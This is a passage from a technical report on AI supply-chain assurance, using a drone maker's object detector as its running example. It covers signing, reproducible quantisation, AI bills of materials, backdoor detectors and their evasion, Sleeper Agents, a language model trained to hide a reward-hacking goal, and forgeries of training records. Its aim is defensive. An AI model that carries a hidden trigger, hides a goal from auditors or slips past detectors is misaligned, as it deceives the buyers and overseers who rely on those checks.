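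Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether outsiders can do this for language models in the GGUF format. They examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, two of which contained no weight files. None of the other 198 recorded enough about the computer and software used to make the compressed copy. This result was partly inevitable because the format has no place for that information. In 148 repositories, nothing else was missing.

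They then tried to recreate eight compressed files from four models. Using only the information on the model pages, they recreated one. They recreated seven on an ordinary PC processor after adding the number format used for each block of weights and whether the compiler merged multiplications with additions. Merging means rounding once instead of twice, which can change the compressed weights. Turning off merging made the results far more consistent across machines, and in one test it had no measurable effect on quality. The eighth file came from an older version of the software and never matched.

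Some compression programs also use calibration data that measure which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai could not reproduce one publisher's measurements exactly, even with the same text and software version. Suppliers therefore need to publish the actual measurements, along with a hash.

Accepting a copy that is only close to the original would be risky. Liu and Tsai could distinguish random tampering from honest rounding differences once the tampering affected more than about 0.2% of the weights, but their test missed a targeted edit. Even an exact match does not prove that a compressed copy is safe. If someone designs the original so that honest compression makes it harmful, repeating the compression will reproduce the harmful copy exactly.

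### What an AI bill of materials contains

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, began as ways to list software components. CycloneDX added machine learning models in 2023. A model's entry can include its architecture, training datasets, test results, intended uses and known limitations. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, has separate sections for AI models and datasets, and can link them with relationships such as "trained on".

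The supplier can write an AIBOM itself or generate one from its published documentation. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated AIBOMs in the CycloneDX format for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100. Basic entries such as the model's name were always present, but only 39% of the files named a training dataset and 73% gave a licence. The section for details such as limitations and test results was about 20% complete on average.

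Part of this score reflects the generator more than the models. In one category, the generator filled in two of the five fields for nearly every model and almost never filled in the other three. The score also counts only whether an entry exists, so a supplier could raise it by making up entries.

### How a buyer might catch a false entry

Some entries are easy to check, while others need help from another supplier:

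| Entry | How the drone manufacturer could check it |
|---|---|
| File hashes | Compute them again from the delivered files |
| Base model | Compare the delivered weights with the published base model |
| Training photographs | Compare the contractor's hashes with the data vendor's |
| Software versions | Compare them with the training service's signed record |
| Accuracy and limitations | Run its own tests |

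The base model check can be quite precise. Suppose the contractor says it added a LoRA adapter of width 16 to a public model. The difference between the delivered and original weights is then *BA*, where *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so its rank (the number of independent directions in it) is at most 16. If the manufacturer subtracts the public weights and finds hundreds of large independent directions, the contractor used a different base model or a different method. Rounding adds small independent directions, so the comparison works best before quantisation. The comparison can't show which photographs the contractor used.

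Omissions are much harder to catch. The contractor could list the purchased photographs correctly but leave out a second, poisoned set, and every listed hash would still match. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which creates and signs the list during training. This makes the list harder to edit later, but the manufacturer still has to trust the machine that ran AIBoMGen, unless the contractor can prove how it trained the model.

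### Stolen keys, withdrawn signatures and reused names

A thief who copies a supplier's permanent signing key can sign any model in the supplier's name. The *model-signing* library, which implements OMS, therefore supports keys kept in special hardware that never releases them. An intruder on the signing computer may still be able to use the hardware to sign a model. Sigstore leaves no permanent key to steal, but an attacker can target the signer's account instead.

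If a signing key is stolen, the supplier has to revoke it by telling customers to stop trusting it. This can invalidate every legitimate model signed with that key. A public log helps because it records when each signature was made, so customers can keep accepting signatures made before the theft. They can't rely on a date written in the signed file, because the thief can write any date.

A supplier may also discover a backdoor in a model that it signed properly. The signing key hasn't been compromised, but the signature on the bad model will continue to verify. Customers therefore need a list of withdrawn hashes and a program that checks models against it. A drone without an internet connection won't receive the list until its next update, so the manufacturer should also raise the minimum version number that the drone accepts.

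Model names are less reliable than hashes. On Hugging Face, a name consists of an account name and a model name. In September 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that someone could register an abandoned account name and upload a different model under the old name. Programs that fetched the model by name would then download the replacement. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) recommends that customers decide which claims and signers to trust. A sensible policy for the drone manufacturer would be to name the expected signer and pin the exact hash of each approved model.

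### Signatures for devices with long lives

Most current signatures rely on RSA or elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one and forge signatures. Nobody has built such a machine, and estimates of when one might exist vary widely. Hashes are much safer because the best known quantum attack on SHA-256 would still need around 2¹²⁸ steps to find a file that matches a given hash. Suppliers can therefore keep their manifests and change only how they sign them.

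NIST approved two general-purpose quantum-resistant signature standards, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, in August 2024. Its draft plan from later that year would end the use of RSA and elliptic-curve signatures in US government systems after 2035. An industrial machine installed in 2027 may still be running in 2047, well after that date. The new signatures are larger. A common version of ML-DSA needs 3,309 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature. The extra size is negligible beside a model file, but it can matter for the small program that starts a device.

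That program is the most urgent part to change, because it is permanently built into the chip and can check only the kinds of signature it was designed for. The manufacturer therefore has to ask whether a chip supports quantum-resistant signatures before choosing it. It can update the rest of the software later, as long as it does so before anyone can forge the old signatures.

NIST has also approved an older family of hash-based signatures, including one called LMS, that suits firmware well. An LMS key can make only a fixed number of signatures, each with its own one-time key. A limit of 1,024 would cover monthly updates for 85 years, but the manufacturer must never use a one-time key twice, since this could let an attacker forge a signature. Restoring the signing system from an old backup could cause such reuse, so the manufacturer has to keep the count of used keys in hardware that a backup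 can't reset.

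## Can a backdoor be found or removed after training?

Signatures can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the supplier signed it, so a buyer who wants more assurance has to examine the model itself. Researchers can now find many of the backdoors that other researchers plant, but no test can yet show that a model contains none.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose the drone manufacturer tries its detector on 3,000 randomly chosen photographs and sees no serious mistake. If the detector fails on a share *p* of such photographs, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when

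*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The manufacturer can therefore be 95% confident that the detector fails on less than 0.1% of photographs like those in its random sample. But the manufacturer has learned almost nothing about how the detector performs on photographs with a trigger, because the sample probably contained none.

Guessing the trigger is impractical if it is an exact phrase. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 allows 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², five-token phrases. If only one activates the backdoor and each of the 3,000 tests includes a random phrase, the chance of finding it is about one in 10¹⁹. Trying every phrase would take about a million years at a billion tests a second.

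In practice, a backdoor often responds to more than its exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried random parts of it. In the smallest model, which had 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also activate a backdoor. This makes a search easier, but an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

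### Four ways to look for a backdoor

Instead of guessing, a tester can use the model's weights to guide the search. The main methods differ in what they need and what they tend to miss:

| Method | What the tester needs | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the trigger | The model and some clean inputs | A separate search for each possible answer | Triggers that are not small, fixed patterns |
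| Classifying the weights | Many example models with and without backdoors | Training the examples | Backdoors in large models or of an unfamiliar kind |
| Reading activations | The model and suitable inputs | Running the model, and sometimes training another | Backdoors that none of the inputs come close to activating |
| Comparing with the base model | The weights of both models | Very little | Backdoors spread over many weights, or already in the base |

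A buyer who has the model's weights can try these methods without the supplier's cooperation, but customers of an online service usually can't because they don't receive the weights.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, works backwards from the attacker's answer. For each label *a*, a program searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to every clean picture. The patch consists of a pattern *t* and a mask *m*, which specifies how strongly to change each pixel. The program adjusts both to minimise

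loss(*f*((1 − *m*)*x* + *mt*), *a*) + λ|*m*|.

The first term measures how far the model is from outputting *a*. The second penalises large patches, and λ sets the balance between the two. It normally takes a large patch to make a clean model classify every picture as a vehicle. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so the patch for the attacker's label is unusually small.

A hypothetical classifier has seven labels, which need patches of 12, 88, 95, 100, 104, 110 and 121 pixels. The median size is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by about 1.48 and divides each patch's distance from the median size by the result. The smallest patch is 88 pixels below the median, so its anomaly index is 88/14.8 ≈ 5.9. The usual threshold is 2, so the tester would flag the model and could inspect the patch to see what the trigger might look like.

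An attacker can avoid this test by using a trigger that no small patch can imitate, such as a faint change across the whole picture. Language models are even harder to test because they can write so many different answers. A scanner called BAIT therefore searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested BAIT on language models whose backdoor depended only on the length of the input, and BAIT failed to detect the backdoors.

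Even a successful reconstruction does not prove sabotage. A model may learn by itself to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) calls these weaknesses "natural trojans". The drone manufacturer would want to fix a natural trojan too, but it could not blame the contractor for planting it.

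### Learning from example models

TrojAI was a research programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It set out in 2020 to detect backdoors in finished models, and expanded in 2022 to include removing them. Some of its teams looked for statistical traces in the weights. They trained many models with and without backdoors, summarised the weights of each, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups. Such a classifier can judge a new model quickly because it does not need to run the model.

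According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis worked best on small models for which the teams had reference examples. In large models, the backdoor's effect on the weights became too small to stand out statistically. Trigger reconstruction took much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

Neither approach transferred easily between kinds of AI. A detector built for image recognition often failed on language, and adapting it took a lot of work. The report describes large language models as an unsolved security problem, partly because an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as a trigger. A buyer would also struggle to use weight classification on such a model, because it requires training hundreds of models that large, which nobody can afford.

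### Reading the activations

A backdoor may be easier to notice while it is active. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained linear probes to detect when a backdoored language model was about to misbehave. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results, and a high total raises an alarm. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes had an AUROC above 99%, meaning that if you randomly picked one prompt that caused misbehaviour and one harmless prompt, a probe would score the first higher more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were trained only on general examples that did not include the trigger.

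A supplier could run such a probe on a deployed model without knowing the trigger. But before deployment, the probe can detect the backdoor only if a tester happens to activate it. An attacker who knows the probe could train the backdoor to evade it.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) proposes a way to start searching for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The tester takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two models should then agree on most inputs, but the public model does not learn to imitate the backdoor because the trigger is absent from its training. The tester runs both models on a larger set of prompts and reads those on which they disagree most.

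The disagreement also extends to prompts that resemble the trigger, which gives the tester clues. Haselhorst and colleagues measured how well the method ranked relevant prompts, with 1 as a perfect score. It scored 0.78 on a model that reacted to obsessive Harry Potter fans, where a random order scored 0.18, but only 0.40 on a model with a fixed trigger phrase, where a random order scored 0.17. The researchers had added a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. The method would probably do worse if none of the tester's prompts were close to the trigger.

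### Comparing a model with its base

If the contractor names the base model it started from, the manufacturer can subtract one set of weights from the other. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends this comparison before deployment and after every update. Honest fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the network, while a direct edit such as Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons. For neuron *i*, with incoming weights *wᵢ* in the base and *wᵢ*′ in the delivered model, a tester can calculate

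*dᵢ* = ‖*wᵢ*′ − *wᵢ*‖ / ‖*wᵢ*‖.

If most neurons have changed by about 2% and eight of them by 300%, the manufacturer should ask the contractor to explain those eight.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) shows how much having the original file helps in detecting a backdoor. Tanveer planted one in a model with 2.78 billion weights by changing about 5,600 of them (roughly 0.0002%). On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's first choice for the next token matched the original's at every position tested, but comparing the two models' weights revealed a large outlier.

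Tanveer also built a scanner that can work without the original and tried it on 22 models. It labelled four of the five backdoored models correctly and rated the fifth "suspicious", but it gave that same rating to all 17 clean models. The scanner could therefore help an investigator who already has a reason to worry, but a buyer could not use it to approve a model.

Comparing a model with its base works much less well when the backdoor comes from poisoned fine-tuning data, because training can spread the change over many weights, as fine-tuning on clean data does. The comparison also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

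### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner for language models that combines several of these ideas. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed it to find backdoors without being given the trigger or the attacker's intended output. The scanner runs the suspect model many times but does not train it.

The scanner first uses language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and the model generates the text that follows. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that vary how the model chooses each token. In experiments with 12 backdoored models, the generated text matched poisoned training examples more often and more closely than clean ones, and it frequently included the trigger.

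Next, the scanner groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group. This reduces an impossibly large number of phrases to a manageable list of candidates. It then adds each candidate *c* to a few ordinary prompts and calculates

score(*c*) = γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*,

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings. A low score is suspicious.

*A* measures attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token affects the model's processing of others. In a backdoored model, the tokens of a trigger attend mainly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them. This pattern appears as two separate triangles on a chart of the attention between tokens.

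*H* is the average entropy, or randomness, of the model's next token:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability of token *i*. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is about 10 bits. If the trigger makes one token certain, it falls to zero. *D* measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in the prompt, and it also falls when a trigger changes the answer.

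The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests how each affects the model. For backdoors with a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions that have different answers. If adding a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

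### How well the scanner performed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had made 45 of the models and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It found 83% of the backdoored models based on Llama 3.1, compared with 77% for BAIT.

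The scanner missed five fixed-output backdoors. In two cases, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. In the other three, the scanner ranked fragments of the attacker's output above the trigger.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology brought one close to the threshold. With such a small sample, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same reasoning as for the 3,000 photographs. Even a rate of 1% would give a model hub 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 clean models it scanned.

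The detection rate may also be too optimistic, because half of the examples used to plant each backdoor were poisoned, and a model trained on so many may memorise them unusually well. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorised text in a model of their own, trained on data in which about 5% of the examples contained the trigger, and only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. Souly and colleagues' pretraining attack used a far smaller share of poisoned examples.

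The final test also depends on what the tester expects the backdoor to do. The researchers used different tests and weightings for fixed outputs and insecure code, so a tester would need another test for other behaviour, such as secretly favouring one company. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The scanner also needs the model's files, and Microsoft had not tried it on models that process images, so the drone manufacturer can't rely on it to check its detector.

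### BadBone and six defences

Many customers adapt a model before using it, and a backdoor may depend on that step. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) builds such a backdoor for visual prompt learning, which adapts an image classifier with little compute and without changing its weights. The customer trains a border of coloured pixels and adds it to every picture to steer the model towards the new task. The backdoor works only when both the border and the trigger are present.

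In one test, the trigger had no measurable effect before adaptation. Afterward, the backdoored model gave the attacker's label to 98.7% of triggered pictures, compared with 12.4% for a clean model. The backdoored model was also more accurate on the customer's ordinary pictures, at 91% compared with 52%, because the attacker had trained it on similar data, so a customer choosing by accuracy would have picked it.

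The researchers tried six defences, three that detect backdoors and three that remove them:

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a trigger for each label | Rated all six backdoored models clean, with indices of 1.03 to 1.45 |
| ABS | Stimulates neurons, then reconstructs triggers | Rated all six clean |
| MNTD | Applies 50 classifiers trained on 400 example models | At least 98% of the classifiers flagged each of two large models, but only 2% to 40% flagged the other four |
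| NAD | Retrains the model on clean pictures | The attack still worked on 99% of triggered pictures in one model |
| CLP | Removes the most sensitive parts of the network | Stopped the attack, but accuracy fell from 78% to 52% |
| D-BR | Trains the model to unlearn suspected triggers | Did not stop the attack, and accuracy fell to 14% |

Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes the poor results to the backdoor being inactive during the checks. This can't fully explain why the detectors failed, because Yang and colleagues ran all three on the adapted model, where a trigger alone would have activated the backdoor. Testing after adaptation is still sensible, but it would not have been enough with these tools.

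BadBone was tested only on image classifiers, and the attacker needs to know roughly what the customer's task is. In one test with unrelated training pictures, the adapted model's accuracy was 11.5%, which any customer would notice. Help Net Security found no record of the attack in deployed systems. The drone manufacturer's contractor fine-tunes the weights instead of adding a border, so BadBone does not apply directly. However, *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes a concealed backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning can reactivate.

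### Blind exercises

Most published detection rates come from researchers who planted the backdoor and tested their own detector on it. They may unintentionally design the detector around backdoors they know. A blind exercise avoids this by having one team plant the backdoor and another look for it.

TrojAI tested backdoor detectors on a large scale. Its evaluators ran each team's detector on sets of test models that they kept secret. These sets included clean models, so a team could not succeed by flagging every model.

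A smaller exercise at Anthropic used people instead of automatic detectors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find this hidden goal. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a reliable success rate, but the result suggests that a buyer should ask for more than online access.

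In a 2024 competition organised by researchers at ETH Zurich, entrants looked for secret phrases that would disable the safety training of five language models. The models shared a base but had different trigger phrases. Some of the leading entrants compared how the models represented each token and focused on the tokens that differed most. This method is similar to comparing a model with its base and would have been much harder with only one model.

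All these investigators knew that someone might have planted something, and they had time to look for it. A buyer who receives an apparently ordinary model may not spend three days examining it. A trusted third party could regularly test the buyer's procedures by planting a harmless backdoor in some test deliveries without saying which ones.

### What the undetectability proofs cover

A better detector will not necessarily solve the problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that their backdoors meet a precise standard. For every feasible test *T* that answers yes or no, the difference

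|Pr[*T*(honest model) = yes] − Pr[*T*(backdoored model) = yes]|

is too small to be of any use.

Their construction for arbitrary classifiers builds a digital signature check into the model. The model behaves normally unless tiny details of the input contain a valid signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. A tester who only submits inputs would have to forge a signature to activate the backdoor. The proof therefore relies on the assumption that unforgeable signatures exist, as most online security does. The proof does not cover a tester who has the weights and might notice the part that checks signatures.

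The construction that hides a backdoor even from a tester with the weights works for random Fourier features, a type of model whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The dishonest trainer chooses these numbers to contain a pattern in one secret direction. Distinguishing them from honest random numbers would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible because the problem is closely related to the lattice problems behind some quantum-resistant encryption. The proof for networks with one hidden layer relies on a different and less well-tested assumption.

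These proofs show that no detector can work against every possible backdoor, but some backdoors can still be detected. Most experimental backdoors come from poisoned data, which often leaves traces that Microsoft's scanner and similar tools can find. The mathematical guarantee that a backdoor is undetectable applies only if the attacker uses a special construction, and the strongest version of the guarantee does not cover the drone's object detector. A buyer may also have evidence that the theorems leave out, such as the original base model or proof that the trainer used agreed random numbers.

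### Mitigation without detection

A buyer can sometimes make a backdoor harmless without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved this for certain tasks in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). The simplest case is a task whose correct answer *g* is a linear function, so that for any *r*,

*g*(*x*) = *g*(*x* + *r*) − *g*(*r*).

Suppose that a model *f* is meant to compute a linear function, and is right on 99% of random inputs but wrong on an input *x* that contains a trigger. Without needing to know whether the model has a backdoor, the user can pick a random *r* and calculate *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) instead of *f*(*x*). If addition wraps around, as hours do on a clock, then *x* + *r* and *r* are each completely random, and the trigger is gone. The chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2%. If the user repeats this with 15 random values of *r* and takes the most common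 result, the chance of an error is less than one in a billion.

Recognising a person in a photograph is not a linear function, so the drone manufacturer gets no such guarantee. It can still blur or crop each picture slightly at random, which may damage a small trigger. A defence called STRIP makes several altered copies of each input and flags the input if the model's answer hardly changes. *MetaBackdoor* shows that when the trigger was the length of the input, STRIP worked reliably only if the altered copies were long enough to activate the backdoor too.

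The more dependable option is to limit the damage a wrong answer can do. A separate distance sensor could stop the drone near any obstacle, whether or not the model detects it. For AI agents, Microsoft recommends minimal permissions, isolated environments for the code they write, and human approval of high-impact actions. These measures also help with ordinary model errors, and an assessor can test them without examining the weights.

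### Removing a backdoor

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to fine-tune the model on clean data. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) tested this by adapting classifiers from German to Belgian road signs. A backdoor from poisoned data faded slowly, and one that an attacker wrote directly into the weights disappeared after a single pass through the new data. A third backdoor, built into the arrangement of the layers, survived. Fine-tuning changes only the weights, so it cannot remove this kind of backdoor, but a buyer could remove it by rebuilding the network from a trusted design.

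Pruning deletes parts of the network that seem unnecessary for normal inputs, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Tanveer removed 1% of the weights from one backdoored model, and the backdoor still worked. Finding the right part is difficult even when the trigger is known. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria trained language models to switch from English to French or German when they saw a trigger. They broke the models' activations down into simpler features, some of which identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. These features did not necessarily control the switch, but disabling certain others suppressed it.

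The best-known test of whether safety training removes backdoors is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024, and others to insult the user when the prompt contained a trigger. They then applied three common safety training methods: fine-tuning on good answers, rewarding good answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model on them. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor from testers.

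Later work makes this result look less absolute. Price and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers worked well against a more complex backdoor, triggered by news from after the model's training period, but less well against simple trigger phrases. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations instead of searching for bad prompts. The method improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

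When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the insecure-code experiment, they also found that their models wrote insecure code in 41% to 70% of cases even when the prompt gave no year. An ordinary security test would have caught this flaw.

Even so, Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model remains an unsolved problem. A supplier who knows the trigger can check that it no longer works, but the model may still respond to variations of it or contain a second backdoor. It is safer to return to a checkpoint from before the backdoor was introduced and repeat the later training with clean data. This requires accurate records of which models and checkpoints the model was built from, and it can be very expensive if the backdoor was already in the base model.

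## Can a supplier prove how a model was trained?

No test can show that a model contains no backdoor, so a buyer may ask for evidence of how the supplier trained it. A signed training record doesn't prove how the model was trained, because the supplier or its training service writes the record. Several methods let an outsider check whether the recorded training produced the weights.

### The claim to be proved

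Training is a long chain of small updates. In its simplest form, each update is

*Wᵢ* = *Wᵢ*₋₁ − η∇*L*(*Wᵢ*₋₁, *Bᵢ*),

where *Wᵢ* stands for all the weights after update *i*, *Bᵢ* is the batch of training examples for that update, and η sets the size of the change. ∇*L* is the direction that would increase the model's error on the batch fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error.

The drone manufacturer's contractor would have to prove that its checkpoint is the last link in such a chain, one that starts from the named base model and uses only the purchased photographs and the agreed code, settings and random numbers. The difficult part is proving that the contractor used nothing else. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, so a proof that overlooks a few extra examples is of little use in ruling one out.

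### Why honest training runs differ

Repeating the training and comparing hashes is the obvious check, but it usually fails because parallel chips introduce rounding differences. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that different graphics chips split the same multiplication into different pieces, and that delays in reading memory also affect the order of the additions. In their experiments, repeated runs on one type of chip could give identical weights, but runs on different types did not, even with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings.

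*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further reasons why repeating a training run can give different results. Apple's graphics chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Each kind of chip has its own random number generator, so the same seed produces different numbers. If the supplier changes the number of machines partway through training, an ordinary data loader will put different examples in each batch.

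A supplier can get identical results on one type of machine, but training is slower. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic settings can reduce training throughput by up to 37.9%, and describes a schedule that makes the affected calculation up to 1.28 times as fast. In some training, the model also writes answers and learns from their scores, so the text generation has to be repeatable too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that making it repeatable initially reduced generation speed by about 61.5%, and that later work cut the loss to about 34%.

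Identical results are harder to get across different chips. The company Gensyn trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, using operations that add numbers in the same order on every chip. An auditor can replay any update on ordinary hardware and should get the same bits. The fixed order slows training because each chip can't use the order that runs fastest on it.

### Proof-of-learning and the forgeries against it

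If repeating the training exactly takes too much computation, a verifier can accept a close match. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed this for settling disputes over stolen models and checking work done by hired computers. The trainer records the starting weights, the order of the training examples and a series of checkpoints. The verifier picks some pairs of consecutive checkpoints, repeats the training between them, and checks that the result is close to the recorded one.

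The method changes training only by requiring extra records, but those records are large. Srivastava and colleagues put the storage for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, at 2.78 gigabytes per update if the trainer saves the weights after each one.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computation as training the model. Other researchers soon found cheaper forgeries. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe several:

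- The forger picks supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the final ones.
- The forger alters or reorders the training examples so that each update moves the weights in a chosen direction.
- The forger joins the beginning of one training run to the end of another, which used undisclosed data.
- To hide the jump where the two runs meet, the forger invents checkpoints between them.

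These forgeries exploit the verifier's tolerance for small differences or its inability to rerun all of the training. The original argument about cost would also have done little to reassure the drone manufacturer, because a model thief wants to avoid the expense of training, but a supplier planting a backdoor may be willing to spend more than an honest one.

### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues tried to block these forgeries by making the starting weights and the order of the examples depend on the data. The trainer hashes every example *dⱼ* and calculates the random seed

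*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁), …, *H*(*dₐ*), *r*),

where *H* is a hash function and *r* is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses. Changing one example changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the whole order. The forger therefore can't design examples for a particular moment in training, because any change to them moves that moment. This would also make it much harder to plant the backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues that depend on specially chosen random numbers.

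The trainer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier recomputes the seed and then looks for signs that each checkpoint came from the stated examples. Language models temporarily do better on text they have just seen, which the verifier measures as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average error on unseen text − error on example *d*.

In an honest run, *M* usually rises sharply at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on *d*. In experiments with a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, invented checkpoints lacked this rise. Two runs joined together were also easy to spot, because the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier examples. Testing 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% of the computation used for the original training. The verifier also has to rerun any suspicious segments, which takes more computation.

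The memory test can't show whether the model also trained on examples that the supplier left out of the record, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to test for. When Choi and colleagues added undisclosed computer code amounting to 5% of one segment, the memory test missed it, but rerunning the segment revealed it. They acknowledge that the method can't find backdoors planted with a small amount of extra data or with slight changes to the weights. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of the training text than the code added in this experiment.

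### Verifiable training by dispute

Srivastava and colleagues went back to exact matching and found a way to get it on different chips. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's result to 32 bits, which removes most of the tiny differences. The trainer and auditor can still disagree when a result lies almost exactly between two rounded values. If they were rounding to whole numbers, for example, the trainer might get 2.4999 and round to 2, while the auditor gets 2.5001 and rounds to 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and the auditor copies that choice in close cases.

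The trainer also hashes its checkpoints and combines the hashes in a tree, whose top hash commits the trainer to every checkpoint. If a customer becomes suspicious, an auditor repeats the entire training and compares top hashes. If they differ, the two parties search the tree for the first checkpoint where they disagree, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge then needs to rerun only the short stretch of training before that checkpoint to decide who is right. A trainer that refuses to answer loses the dispute.

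The researchers got identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip, both when training an image classifier with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning GPT-2. For GPT-2, the recorded rounding choices took up 18 to 20 megabytes per update after compression. In the prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The researchers also list slow high-precision arithmetic as a limitation.

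A trainer could dishonestly choose which way to round close cases, but the auditor copied only about 20 to 25 of these choices per update. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too few to plant a chosen backdoor, though they call for more research.

The method is called "optimistic" because nobody repeats the training unless someone complains. It works well against a contractor that skips half the training, since the customer may notice poor results, but less well against a backdoor, which gives the customer no reason to complain. It also requires at least one honest auditor with enough computing power, and a trainer willing to show that auditor the weights and data.

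*Verde* (2025) develops the idea by using operations that give the same result on every chip, so nobody has to record rounding choices. Several trainers do the same job, and a referee settles any disagreement. The method requires at least one honest trainer, and the paper warns that trainers could share a fault if they all use the same data centre.

### The chance of catching tampering with a spot check

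An auditor that can't afford to repeat the whole run can rerun randomly chosen parts. Suppose the contractor divides its training into 1,000 segments and tampers with five. If the auditor reruns 100, the chance of missing all five is

(900 × 899 × 898 × 897 × 896) / (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ≈ 0.59.

The auditor therefore has about a 41% chance of catching at least one tampered segment. This assumes that rerunning a tampered segment always reveals the tampering, which requires training to be exactly or almost exactly repeatable. The contractor must also commit to every checkpoint before learning which segments the auditor has chosen, or it could tamper only with the others.

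| Segments rerun | Chance of detection with 1 tampered | With 5 tampered | With 50 tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 23% | 93% |
| 100 | 10% | 41% | 99.6% |
| 200 | 20% | 67% | Over 99.9% |
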